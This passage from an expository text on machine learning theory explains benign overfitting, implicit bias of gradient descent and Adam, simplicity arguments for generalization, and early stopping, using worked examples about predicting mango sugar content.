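The table has a catch. It counts only the harm from noise, and with 10,000 features of equal variance the minimum-norm solution recovers on average only 1% of the true weights from 100 examples. It would predict almost nothing. For benign overfitting, the noise has to become harmless while the signal survives. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution achieves both. (Gradient descent that starts from zero weights also reaches this solution, for reasons that belong to the next section.)

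Suppose a laboratory predicts the sugar content of mangoes from 10,001 measurements of each mango, which vary independently around zero. One measurement is strong, with variance λ₁ across mangoes. The other 10,000 are weak, each with variance λ, and are unrelated to sugar. The sample has 100 mangoes, and their sugar readings contain noise of variance σ².

The minimum-norm rule fits the error in one mango's reading by adding to its weights a small multiple of that mango's pattern of weak measurements. For that mango, the contributions from the 10,000 measurements all have the same sign and add up to the whole error. A new mango has an unrelated pattern, so the contributions have mixed signs and mostly cancel, typically leaving 1/√10,000, or 1%, of the original error. The leftovers from 100 recorded errors have random signs, so their variances add up to 100 × 0.01² × σ² = 0.01σ².

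Estimating the strong measurement's weight from 100 noisy readings adds a similar amount, about σ²/100. In total, noise raises the expected squared error on new mangoes by about 0.02σ². No rule can have an expected squared error below σ², so as long as this rule keeps the signal, it is only about 2% worse than the best possible one, even though it reproduces every faulty reading in the sample exactly.

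Bartlett and colleagues' theorem covers unequal variances as well. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the inputs, which are the variances of the data along its principal directions. After setting aside the k strongest directions, they measure how many directions effectively remain by two *effective ranks*:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

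(R_k is a count of directions here and has nothing to do with the risks R_S and R_P.) If m equal directions remain, both ranks are m. If a few of the remaining directions dominate, both are lower. The theorem takes the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. If that k is small compared with n, the excess risk from noise is, up to constant factors,

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k}\right)$$

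The first term is the error from estimating k weights from n examples, and the second is the error that remains after the noise has spread over the weak directions. In the laboratory, k = 1 and R₁ = 10,000, which gives 1/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.02. If k is at least a fixed fraction of n, the excess risk stays above a constant multiple of σ², and overfitting isn't benign.

The model keeps most of the signal only if the variance of the strong measurement, λ₁, is much larger than the variance of each weak one, λ. The weak measurements can fit part of the signal in the sample, just as they fit the noise, and the minimum-norm rule uses them for this when it keeps the weights small. In the laboratory, the strong measurement gets about λ₁/(λ₁ + 100λ) of its true weight, so the rule keeps half the signal when λ₁ is 100 times λ and 99% when it is 10,000 times λ. The theorem's corresponding condition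 is that r₀/n be small. Here r₀ = 1 + 10,000λ/λ₁ and n = 100, so λ₁ must be far more than 100 times λ.

These requirements are hard to satisfy together. The weak directions must be numerous and similar in variance to hide the noise, but their total variance must be small compared with n times the strongest variance, or they absorb the signal. For data with infinitely many directions and a fixed covariance, Bartlett and colleagues found that only a narrow range of spectra satisfies both requirements as n grows. Among eigenvalues of the form 1/(k^α ln^β(k+1)), overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β exceeds 1. The conditions are much looser when the dimension is high but finite. The strong variances may then fall off exponentially fast, as long as every direction also has the same small amount of extra variance and there are far more directions than examples. The extra variance must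 be small in total, though not exponentially small.

A larger sample doesn't always help in such a problem. With 1,000 mangoes instead of 100, the formula for the noise gives 0.001 + 0.1, about five times as much as before, because the model has to spread ten times as many errors across the same 10,000 directions.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Many results on benign overfitting let the number of dimensions grow along with the sample. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, consider it more realistic to fix the problem and let only the sample grow. They classify learning procedures by the limit of their expected population risk on noisy data:

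| Class | Limit for classification | Limit for squared loss | An interpolating example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | the Bayes risk | the Bayes risk | a weighted average of labels, with weights that become infinite at each example |
| Tempered | above the Bayes risk but below guessing | finite but above the Bayes risk | copying the nearest example |
| Catastrophic | the error rate of guessing | infinite | a polynomial with just enough coefficients to pass through every example |

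The *one-nearest-neighbour* rule gives each new mango the label of the most similar mango in the record. It interpolates, since every recorded mango is its own nearest neighbour. As the record grows, the nearest neighbour becomes almost identical to the new mango, and the prediction disagrees with the new label only if exactly one of the two labels is wrong. With noise rate q, this has probability 2q(1 − q). For q = 10% the error rate tends to 18%, a little under twice the Bayes risk of 10%. For squared loss the limit is exactly twice the noise variance. Each wrong label affects only predictions for similar mangoes, but the share of wrong labels stays the same as the record grows, so collecting more mangoes doesn't remove the excess error. A rule that averages over a slowly growing number of neighbours does approach the Bayes risk, but it no longer interpolates.

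*Kernel regression* can belong to any of the three classes, again depending on how fast the eigenvalues fall. It predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, which is equivalent to linear regression on a very large set of features. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/i^α with α above 1, the population risk of the interpolating solution tends to ασ². The effective rank r_k is then proportional to k, so it reaches n only when k is a fixed fraction of n, and the term k/n never vanishes. For the Laplace kernel, a common measure of similarity, α is (d + 1)/d for d-dimensional inputs. The excess risk is then σ²/d, or 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions. With the smoother Gaussian kernel, the eigenvalues fall faster than any power, and interpolation is catastrophic.

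Kernel regression with a fixed positive weight penalty is benign, but it no longer fits the training data exactly. Mallinar and colleagues derived these limits using approximations that are not fully rigorous, but the limits matched simulations.

### Other norms and other data

The minimum-norm solution of Bartlett and colleagues minimizes the sum of squared weights, but some widely used variants of gradient descent favour other solutions. In some regimes, for example, Adam reaches the interpolating solution whose largest weight is smallest. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, therefore studied the whole family of ℓ_p norms, which measure a set of weights by the p-th root of the sum of |w|^p. Minimizing the sum of squares corresponds to p = 2, the largest weight to p = ∞ and the sum of absolute values to p = 1. Earlier results for norms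 other than ℓ₂ mostly required Gaussian inputs, but Barzilai and Shamir allow any independent features whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

Suppose there are |S| strong features with variances around 1 that contain all the signal, where |S| is much smaller than n, and |N| weak features with variance s² each. For every p above 1, they prove that overfitting is benign if, leaving aside constants and logarithms,

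$$s^2\,|N|^{2-2/p}\,|S|^{\max(2/p-1,\,0)} \;\ll\; n \;\ll\; |N|^{\min(2-2/p,\,1)}$$

The left-hand condition preserves the signal, and the right-hand one leaves enough room for the noise. For p = 2, the conditions match those of Bartlett and colleagues, and in the laboratory example with λ₁ = 1 they require the variance of the weak features to be well below 1/100. For p = ∞, that variance must be well below 1/1,000,000, so the signal is much easier to lose. As p approaches 1, the right-hand condition becomes the harder one to meet. With 100 examples, it requires far more than 1,000 weak features for p = 1.5 and far more than 10¹¹ for p = 1.1. These conditions are sufficient, but Barzilai and Shamir don't claim that they are necessary for every p.

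At p = 1 the guarantee can fail altogether. Suppose that every weak feature is a coin flip, +s or −s, and that there are enough features for every possible pattern of signs across the sample to occur. The norm of the weights needed to fit the remaining errors then depends only on the largest error. The rule sets the strong feature's weight to reduce that error, so a few extreme readings control the result. For a suitable choice of noise, the excess risk is at least σ² ln(n)/9 with probability at least one fifth, and this lower bound grows with the sample size. If the weak features are instead Gaussian with the same variances, the norm depends on the sum of squared errors, and overfitting is benign. The failure example has little direct relevance in practice because it requires a number of features exponential in n, more than 10³² for 100 examples. But it proves that, for some norms, the variances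 alone don't determine whether overfitting is benign.

### Deep networks

The networks that started the discussion behave approximately like linear models with a huge number of features when they are very wide, and the eigenvalues of the features' covariance can fall slowly, as benign overfitting requires. But Bartlett and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't apply even to these very wide networks, because it assumes that the features are built from independent components. They left its extension to deep networks as an open problem. From their calculation, Mallinar and colleagues predict tempered overfitting for very wide networks with the common ReLU activation, with an excess risk that shrinks roughly as 1/d.

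Their experiments with deep networks are consistent with this. They trained Wide ResNets to interpolation on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, animals against vehicles, varying the share of flipped labels and the sample size. More flipped labels led to more test errors, and the difference persisted as the sample grew. In their classification experiments, the curves of test error against label noise seemed to approach a straight line with slope one, on which each additional percentage point of wrong training labels lowers accuracy on correctly labelled test cases by about one point. One-nearest-neighbour has the same slope. Even when the correct answer was the same for every input, a three-layer network trained to fit slightly noisy labels didn't learn that constant answer.

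Mallinar and colleagues cite a proof by Frei and colleagues that interpolating two-layer networks can come close to the best possible error on certain distributions, assuming the sample is not large compared with the number of input dimensions. That assumption partly reconciles the proof with the experiments, which fix the dimension and enlarge the sample. Mallinar and colleagues used datasets of moderate size at most, and they left open whether interpolating deep networks overfit benignly or catastrophically on other tasks.

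When few labels are wrong, tempered overfitting raises the population risk only slightly, so a network can predict well without approaching the Bayes risk. The good test accuracy of interpolating networks on standard benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of benign overfitting in the strict sense.

A model's size and perfect fit don't determine how well it predicts either. *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime* (2019) proves that, in some large classes, certain models with zero training error have very good statistical guarantees while others fail in the worst sense, and that the same is true of sufficiently large deep networks. ERM can't distinguish between these models, because they all have zero training risk. Training is usually said to find the good ones because it favors simple models, though Sterkenburg and colleagues dispute that the word "simple" explains anything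 here.

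## What decides between models with the same training risk?

Suppose a linear model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the training sample has one example, x = (2, 1) with y = 5. The weights (2, 1) fit it exactly, since 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, and so do (2.5, 0) and (0, 5). All three have zero training risk, but for the new input (0, 1) they predict 1, 0 and 5. ERM can return any of them, or any of infinitely many others. Held-out data can distinguish some of these models, but models with the same held-out risk may still behave differently in use.

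Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at (2, 1), even though the loss doesn't favor that fit over others with the same training risk. A procedure's *implicit bias* is its tendency to reach some of these equal-risk models rather than others without an explicit term in the loss that favors them.

### Least squares and the smallest weights

For the squared loss, the gradient with respect to the weights is 2(w·x − y)x, which is always a multiple of x = (2, 1), so every step from zero moves the weights along the same line. With a step size of 0.05, they go from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), then to (1.5, 0.75) and (1.75, 0.875), and the error halves each time. The only exact fit on this line is (2, 1).

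With more examples, each step is a sum of multiples of the recorded inputs, so the weights stay in the *span* of those inputs, which is the set of all such sums. Let w be the exact fit in the span. Any other exact fit is w + v, where v adds nothing to the prediction for any recorded input. That makes v perpendicular to every input in the sample, and therefore to w, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

$$\|w+v\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \|v\|^2$$

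Therefore w has the smallest sum of squared weights of all exact fits, which makes it the minimum-norm solution. In the example, the sums are 5 for (2, 1), 6.25 for (2.5, 0) and 25 for (0, 5). The minimum-norm solution predicts well on noisy data only under conditions like those Bartlett and colleagues worked out.

The result depends on where training starts. From (0, 3), gradient descent ends at (0.8, 3.4) and predicts 3.4 for the new input. The result also depends on the algorithm. Random batches and momentum (which carries over part of the previous step) don't change it for least squares, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017). Adam does change it, because it divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Here the first weight's gradient is always twice the second's, so the division makes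 their steps equal. The weights grow towards (5/3, 5/3), and the prediction for (0, 1) becomes 1.67.

### Logistic regression and the widest margin

Now suppose a straight line perfectly separates the good mangoes in the shopper's record from the bad ones. Let y be +1 for good and −1 for bad, so that the score y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)). Once every prediction is correct, doubling the weights lowers the loss without changing any prediction. No finite weights minimize the loss, and gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit. But the predictions depend only on the direction of the weights, which converges.

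Soudry and colleagues proved that after t steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat w \ln t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \;\text{ such that }\; y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i$$

The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows much more slowly than the first term. The vector ŵ gives the boundary with the widest *margin*, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example. (If the boundary has a threshold, as the shopper's line does, the threshold counts as one more weight, and the limit is not quite the line with the widest margin in the colour–softness square.)

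The margin appears because the gradient is a sum over mangoes, and each mango's contribution shrinks exponentially as its score grows. If two mangoes have scores of 5 and 10 and inputs of equal length, the first has about 150 times as much influence on the next step. When the weights have doubled, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the mangoes nearest the boundary affect the gradient's direction.

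The theorem holds for full-batch gradient descent on separable data, with a small enough fixed step size and any smooth loss with an exponential tail. Unlike the least-squares result, it doesn't depend on the starting point. Convergence is very slow. After t steps, the training loss has fallen like 1/t, but the distance from the limiting direction has fallen only like 1/ln t. Halving the distance that remains after a thousand steps therefore takes about a million steps in total.

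A consequence is that the population risk can rise for one loss while it falls for another. If the limiting boundary misclassifies even a small share of new mangoes, the logistic loss on them grows like ln t, although the error rate may still be improving. Soudry and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

| Epoch | 50 | 200 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
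| Training error | 4% | 0.6% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 11.1% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |

Error fell mostly before the network fitted the sample perfectly, so the table is weak evidence that a growing margin helps. The theorem also covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the others stay fixed. Adam reached zero training error on a simple dataset but did not reach the widest margin.

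### Training as the minimization of another function

These results concern linear models. For deep networks, some researchers have looked for a function, other than the stated loss, that the training steps follow more closely. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, found one for gradient descent with step size α:

$$\tilde R(\theta) = R_S(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{4}\,\|\nabla R_S(\theta)\|^2$$

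The comparison is with *gradient flow*, the continuous path that gradient descent would trace with infinitely small steps. The gradient changes continuously along that path, while a gradient descent step uses only the gradient at its starting point. Write g for that gradient and H for the matrix of second derivatives there. A step of size α moves the parameters by −αg. Gradient flow for time α moves them by −αg + (α²/2)Hg, up to terms of order α³. The term added to the modified loss has gradient (α/2)Hg, so flow on that loss moves the parameters by an additional −(α²/2)Hg, which cancels the difference.

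For the loss θ²/2, a step of size 0.1 takes θ from 1 to 0.9. Flow on the original loss takes it to 0.9048, and flow on the modified loss takes it to 0.9003, which is about 15 times closer to 0.9.

The added term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every model with zero training risk also has zero modified loss. The modified loss therefore affects which of these models training reaches only by changing the path. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that predicts abx from two parameters, a and b. Suppose x = 1 and y = 5, so that every pair with ab = 5 fits. Gradient flow never changes a² − b², but each gradient descent step of size α multiplies it by 1 − α²(5 − ab)². Larger steps therefore lead to more balanced pairs, which have smaller sums of squares. Starting from (3, 1), gradient flow ends with a² + b² at 12.8, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 ends with it at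 12.6. The lowest value among exact fits is 10.

The derivation assumes full-batch training, a sufficiently smooth loss and a moderate step size. Barrett and Dherin couldn't calculate the upper limit on the step size for real networks, but argue from experiments that common settings fall below it. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. Networks trained with larger steps had smaller gradients, a flatter loss surface around them and higher test accuracy. This is a correlation, and step size also affects training in other ways, so adding the squared gradient norm to the loss explicitly was a better test. It raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by more than 12%, though they describe the experiment as only an initial demonstration.

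*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the same modified loss for gradient descent, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends the method to Adam and the related algorithm RMSProp. The extra term appears only when gradient descent is compared with gradient flow. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that a full-batch step is exactly −α times the gradient of the stated loss. The modified loss is a continuous description of the same steps.

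The random batches of SGD add noise to each step. In *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2016) analysed SGD with a constant step size near a minimum. They assumed a quadratic loss, Gaussian noise with the same covariance throughout the region, and steps small enough to treat time as continuous. Under these assumptions, the parameters never settle. Their long-run distribution is a Gaussian centred on the minimum of the stated loss, with covariance proportional to the step size divided by the batch size.

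Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, allowed more general losses and noise. For batches of size b, they wrote the long-run probability of each parameter setting as

$$\rho(\theta) \propto e^{-\Phi(\theta)/T}, \qquad T = \frac{\alpha}{2b}$$

The function Φ, which they call a potential, is lowest where SGD spends most of its time. They proved that Φ equals the training loss if and only if the noise is *isotropic*, or equally strong in every direction and at every point. Otherwise, Φ is stationary at the most likely parameter settings, but the training loss may still have a slope there.

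This can happen with a single parameter. Suppose the loss is θ²/2, the noise has variance 2 + θ near the minimum at 0, and T is 0.1. The most likely value of θ is then −0.1, because noise moves the parameter out of the noisier region on the right more often than out of the less noisy region on the left. With many parameters, noise that is merely stronger in some directions than in others can also shift the most likely settings, and it can drive the parameters around closed loops.

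The proof treats time as continuous and assumes that SGD has a unique long-run distribution. It also assumes that the rest of the motion, which Φ doesn't account for, only circulates, without carrying probability into or out of any region. Chaudhari and Soatto measured the noise in small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The rank of its covariance matrix was only 0.3% to 2% of its dimension, so most directions had almost no noise. They also trained a small network for 100,000 epochs on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Its weights showed slow periodic movements, and the gradient over the whole training set stayed large.

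These measurements support the claim that SGD doesn't simply hover around minima of the loss, but they don't show that low values of Φ go with low population risk. Chaudhari and Soatto infer that link mainly from the way small batches and large steps both strengthen the effect and tend to improve test accuracy. They acknowledge that practical training uses discrete steps and few epochs. The theorem is least applicable when a network fits every example exactly. Under the squared loss, each example's gradient is then zero, so the noise vanishes and SGD stops. Many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, so the long-run distribution isn't unique.

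### Problems that no fixed penalty explains

If implicit bias explains good prediction in general, we should be able to name a *regularizer*, a penalty r(w) on the weights, that is low for the model SGD finds compared with other models that fit equally well. In *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) looked for one in convex problems, where SGD provably achieves low excess risk.

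They started with a loss in two weights that is zero on the half-line of points (a, 1) with a ≥ 0, and elsewhere is half the squared distance to the half-line, measured so that the contours are tilted ellipses. The minimum nearest the origin is (0, 1), but gradient descent from the origin initially moves right as well as up, and with very small steps it ends near (0.19, 1). If the loss instead uses ordinary distance to the full line through the same points, gradient descent from the origin ends at (0, 1).

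Both endpoints are minima of both losses. To account for both runs, a penalty would need the same value at both endpoints and no lower value at any minimum between them. A strongly convex penalty, such as the sum of squared weights, can't meet this condition, because it is always lower at the midpoint of two points with equal penalties. Dauber and colleagues varied the construction to prove that, for every reasonable penalty fixed in advance, there is a convex problem where some other weights have a lower penalty than the ones SGD reaches, and no higher training risk. "Reasonable" excludes only degenerate cases, such as a penalty that is constant away from zero.

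A further construction allows the penalty to depend on the distribution P, but not on the sample. Each example affects a few pairs of weights and determines which of two ways the first step on each pair goes. Both ways lead to the same loss on every possible example, so the final weights are in effect a long record of coin tosses. Whatever the penalty, with probability at least one tenth, the weights that match or beat SGD's on both training risk and penalty form a set so rich that, on some other convex problem, one of its members could fit a whole sample perfectly and still predict badly. Low training risk and low penalty therefore don't explain SGD's success by themselves. The result requires the number of weights to be at least proportional to the number of examples. With far more examples than weights, uniform convergence over all bounded weights gives a guarantee without any further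 preference among them.

The modified losses are compatible with this result because Dauber and colleagues rule out only penalties that stay the same from one sample to the next. Barrett and Dherin's extra term contains the gradient of the training risk, and Φ depends on the dataset and the architecture, so both change with the sample. If a penalty may depend on the sample, some penalty always works, such as the distance to the point where SGD ended, but that one explains nothing. Barrett and Dherin's formula is more informative because anyone can write it down before the run. But it describes a path from a given start, which doesn't by itself imply low population risk, and whether it is also the objective of training is a separate question. The minimum-norm and maximum-margin theorems are also compatible with the result, because each covers a particular family of losses.

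### Does simplicity explain good prediction?

Many researchers answer more generally that training reaches *simple* models and that simple models predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues trace this argument through several versions. Belkin (2021) recommends the smoothest function among those that fit the data perfectly and calls this "a very pure form of Occam's razor". He also uses it to explain the second descent in double descent, because a larger class contains every interpolating model in the smaller one and may contain a smoother one.

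Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a flexible model class, a loss that penalizes poor fit and a bias towards simple solutions are enough to reproduce benign overfitting. He measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Mingard and colleagues (2025) likewise attribute the success of neural networks to a built-in bias towards functions with low Kolmogorov complexity.

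Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such biases may exist, but they object to inferring low population risk from simplicity. They know of no theorem about the simplicity of a single model comparable to the classical theorems about small classes, and they doubt there will be one, because a model is simple only relative to a way of describing it.

The minimum-norm solution depends on how the inputs are described. In the example with weights (2, 1), if the second feature is a length in centimetres, converting it to millimetres changes the input to (2, 10) and the prediction for the same new case from 1 to 4.8. Each solution has the smallest weights in its own units, and the data don't determine which units are right.

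One reply, from *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), is that gradient descent on logistic regression reaches the widest margin, so standard margin bounds explain why it predicts well. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that these bounds use the trained model's norm or margin to define a class of models, then prove uniform convergence over that class. The guarantee still covers the whole class, and it is typically vacuous for interpolating networks.

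Compression bounds are a stronger reply. Before seeing the data, fix a code that gives each model a description in bits, and let K(h) be the length for model h. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

$$R_P(h) \le R_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This bound holds for any P and has a value for each model. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that fits them all and compresses to 1,000 bits has a population risk of at most 8.3%. Compression bounds can also distinguish true labels from random ones. A model that fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes almost always needs about 166,000 bits, which puts the bound above 100%. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) used a more refined version to obtain informative bounds for real networks, and presented them as a form of Occam's razor.

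Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bound is tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code. Lotfi and colleagues justify that assumption on the grounds that real datasets are highly structured, which is a claim about the data and doesn't follow from the theorem.

This answer is largely right. A code could give a ten-bit name to a very complicated model, and if that model fitted the sample, it would get the same guarantee as a simple model with a ten-bit name. The guarantee is stronger for models that someone gave short names in advance, so simplicity helps only if the code gives simpler models shorter names. But the theorem shows that when a model with a short name fits the sample well, the fit is unlikely to be a fluke. We still have to explain why such models exist for real data and why SGD finds them.

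Compression also can't explain benign overfitting of noisy labels. If 15% of 50,000 labels in ten classes are randomly wrong, a model that reproduces every label typically needs at least 54,000 bits, and the bound guarantees only an error rate below about 61%. Such a model isn't simple in Wilson's sense, even if it predicts well.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify a preference for simple models. One is to assume that the world is simple, but they find that hard to believe as a general claim. Another is to argue that people collect and classify data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. The most modest is to justify the preference separately for each domain. They cite Teney and colleagues (2025), who found that the bias of standard ReLU networks is close to optimal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables. Batterman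 and Woodward (2025) attribute deep networks' success on images to specific statistical regularities that these networks are well suited to detect, including power-law correlations.

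## Why stop training early, and what do held-out data add?

Implicit bias affects which of the many models with zero training risk a run reaches, but the trainer can end the run before it reaches any of them. *Early stopping* means ending training while the training risk is still falling. The trainer accepts a worse fit to the sample in the hope of a lower population risk. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) traces the practice to 1989 in neural networks and the same idea to 1974 in applied mathematics.

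### What a stopped run has learned

For least squares, a short calculation gives the state of the model at every moment. Suppose gradient flow starts from zero weights and the loss is half the squared error. The recorded inputs vary more along some of their principal directions than along others. Let the *strength* s of a direction be the average squared value of the inputs along it, let w be the model's current weight in that direction, and let ŵ be the weight in the full least-squares fit. The training risk has slope s(w − ŵ) along the direction, so the distance to ŵ shrinks at rate s. After time t (the number of steps times the step size, for small steps), the weight is

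$$w(t) = (1 - e^{-st})\,\hat w$$

At t = 5, the model has 99.3% of the full weight in a direction of strength 1, but only 4.9% in a direction of strength 0.01. The weak direction reaches 99.3% at t = 500.

This order of learning is useful because label noise disturbs ŵ most in the weak directions. Suppose a laboratory has noisy sugar readings for 100 mangoes, with noise variance σ². For each mango, it also has one measurement of strength 1 and 50 of strength 0.01, all uncorrelated in the sample. In each direction, noise adds (σ²/100)(1 − e^(−st))² to the excess squared error on fresh sugar readings of the same mangoes. The signal that the model hasn't learned yet adds s·w*²·e^(−2st), where w* is the true weight.

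Noise contributes 0.51σ² in total after full training, but only 0.011σ² at t = 5. However, stopping early leaves signal in the weak directions unlearned. If the 50 weak measurements all have the same true weight w*, this unlearned signal contributes 0.45w*², so stopping at t = 5 beats full training as long as w* is below about 1.05σ.

When the labels are noisy, some finite stopping time always beats full training on this measure. Late in training, the error the model can still remove in each direction is proportional to e^(−2st), while the noise it has yet to fit is proportional to e^(−st), which is much larger. But the measure reuses the recorded mangoes, and stopping early doesn't always help on new mangoes, whose measurements differ.

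### Early stopping and ridge regression

*Ridge regression* is least squares with weight decay. With a penalty of strength λ, it gives each direction the fraction s/(s + λ) of its full weight, so it also holds back the weak directions most. Ali and colleagues compare a run stopped at time t with ridge regression at λ = 1/t:

| Method | Strength 1 | Strength 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow stopped at t = 5 | 99.3% | 4.9% |
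| Ridge, λ = 0.2 | 83.3% | 4.8% |
| Ridge, λ = 0.0068 | 99.3% | 59.5% |

With matched settings, the risk of the stopped run is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. Gradient flow leaves a fraction e^(−x) of the weight unlearned, where x = st. Ridge leaves 1/(1 + x), which is at least as large, so the stopped run loses no more signal than ridge. The stopped run learns at most 1.30 times the fraction that ridge does, so noise adds at most 1.30² = 1.69 times as much to its risk. The bound holds for any inputs when risk means error in the weights or error on the recorded inputs. For new inputs, Ali and colleagues prove it for risk averaged over true weights that point in random directions.

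The weights of a stopped run also exactly minimize a different function, the training risk plus a penalty that is larger in weak directions. In a direction of strength s, the penalty's coefficient is s/(e^(st) − 1). At t = 5, this is 0.007 for strength 1 and 0.195 for strength 0.01. The penalty changes with the sample because the directions come from the recorded inputs, so it falls outside the class that Dauber and colleagues ruled out.

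In the last row of the table, early stopping has an advantage because ridge has to learn about 60% of the weak direction to learn the strong one as fully as the stopped run does. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, compare the two methods when the true relation is linear and the inputs have independent components with light tails. They prove that the excess risk of gradient descent, with a suitable stopping time, is always at most a constant times that of ridge. On some problems, the excess risk of ridge is larger by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size, even with the best possible λ.

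*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that the best explicit penalty can be nearly statistically efficient where the best stopping time can't be. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result from Wu and colleagues because they ignore constant factors. If the signal is spread evenly over all directions, ridge with the right λ is the best of these methods, and Ali and colleagues show that the best stopping time has an average risk at most 22% higher.

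### Noisy labels and separable samples

Stopping matters more in logistic regression, where training makes the weights grow without limit if a line separates the classes in the sample. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied models with at least as many parameters as examples, which is enough for such a line to exist. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels follow a logistic model with true weights w*. Because the labels are partly random, no line separates the classes in the population.

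If training continues forever, the population logistic risk goes to infinity. The model's probabilities also become badly *calibrated*, which means they don't match the true frequencies. For example, the model assigns probabilities near 0 or 1 to mangoes that are good 70% of the time. For every problem of this kind, a well-chosen stopping time makes both the excess logistic risk and the calibration error go to zero as the sample grows.

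One of their stopping times ends training when the training risk falls to that of the true weights w* on the same sample. Even the best possible predictor has a positive training risk on noisy labels, so a model whose training risk is far below that value is fitting noise.

Training without early stopping can also raise the error rate. For a class of problems in which the number of features is about n ln n, Wu and colleagues prove that every interpolating classifier has an excess error of at least a constant times 1/√(ln n). To halve this bound, the sample has to grow from n to n⁴, for example from a thousand examples to a trillion. With early stopping, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially in the inverse of the target excess error.

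Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, found a similar separation for a different source of data, in which each class is a Gaussian cloud and a fixed share of the labels is flipped. In their simulation with 972 examples, 3,888 features and 10% flipped labels, the excess error first fell and then rose as training approached interpolation. If the variances of the features fall off as 1/i², the stopped run has an excess error of order n^(−2/3) for n examples, and no method can guarantee a better rate. At this rate, a thousand times as many examples reduce the error by a factor of 100. For interpolating linear classifiers with about n log n features, the excess error is at least of order 1/log n, so going from a thousand examples to a million only halves this lower bound.

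These lower bounds are consistent with benign overfitting, which needs far more weak directions than examples. The interpolating models in these problems have too few such directions to make the effect of the noise small. With n log n features, the noise term n/R_k in the regression formula of Bartlett and colleagues is at least 1/log n, because the effective rank R_k can't exceed the number of features.

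The good stopping times in both classification papers depend on the true weights. Buna and colleagues, for example, stop when the norm of the current weights reaches four times the norm of the best ones. The theorems prove that a good stopping time exists, but a trainer can't compute it from the sample alone.

### When longer training does no harm

Label noise alone doesn't make early stopping worthwhile. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on images of 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles randomly labeled "cat" or "dog". They measured the error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs. In small or shallow networks, this error eventually rose as the network memorized the automobiles. In larger and deeper convolutional networks, it was lowest after the network had fitted every automobile,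 and it barely rose afterwards. The pattern persisted when they gave random labels to some of the cats and dogs instead.

To find out how this is possible, they analysed kernel regression in high dimensions, with a share ε of the labels random and the rest following a linear rule. Two different inputs are almost perpendicular in high dimensions, so the nonlinear part of the kernel gives them almost no similarity. It mostly lets the model adjust its output at a training example without affecting predictions elsewhere. Let b be the strength of this nonlinear part divided by the strength of the linear part. Once the model fits every label, it has learned a fraction s/(s + b) of the component along a direction of strength s, as in ridge regression with penalty b. Predictions for new inputs are therefore still regularized after training to interpolation, because the nonlinear part fits the noise.

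Whether stopping helps depends on how b compares with a critical value:

$$b_c = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

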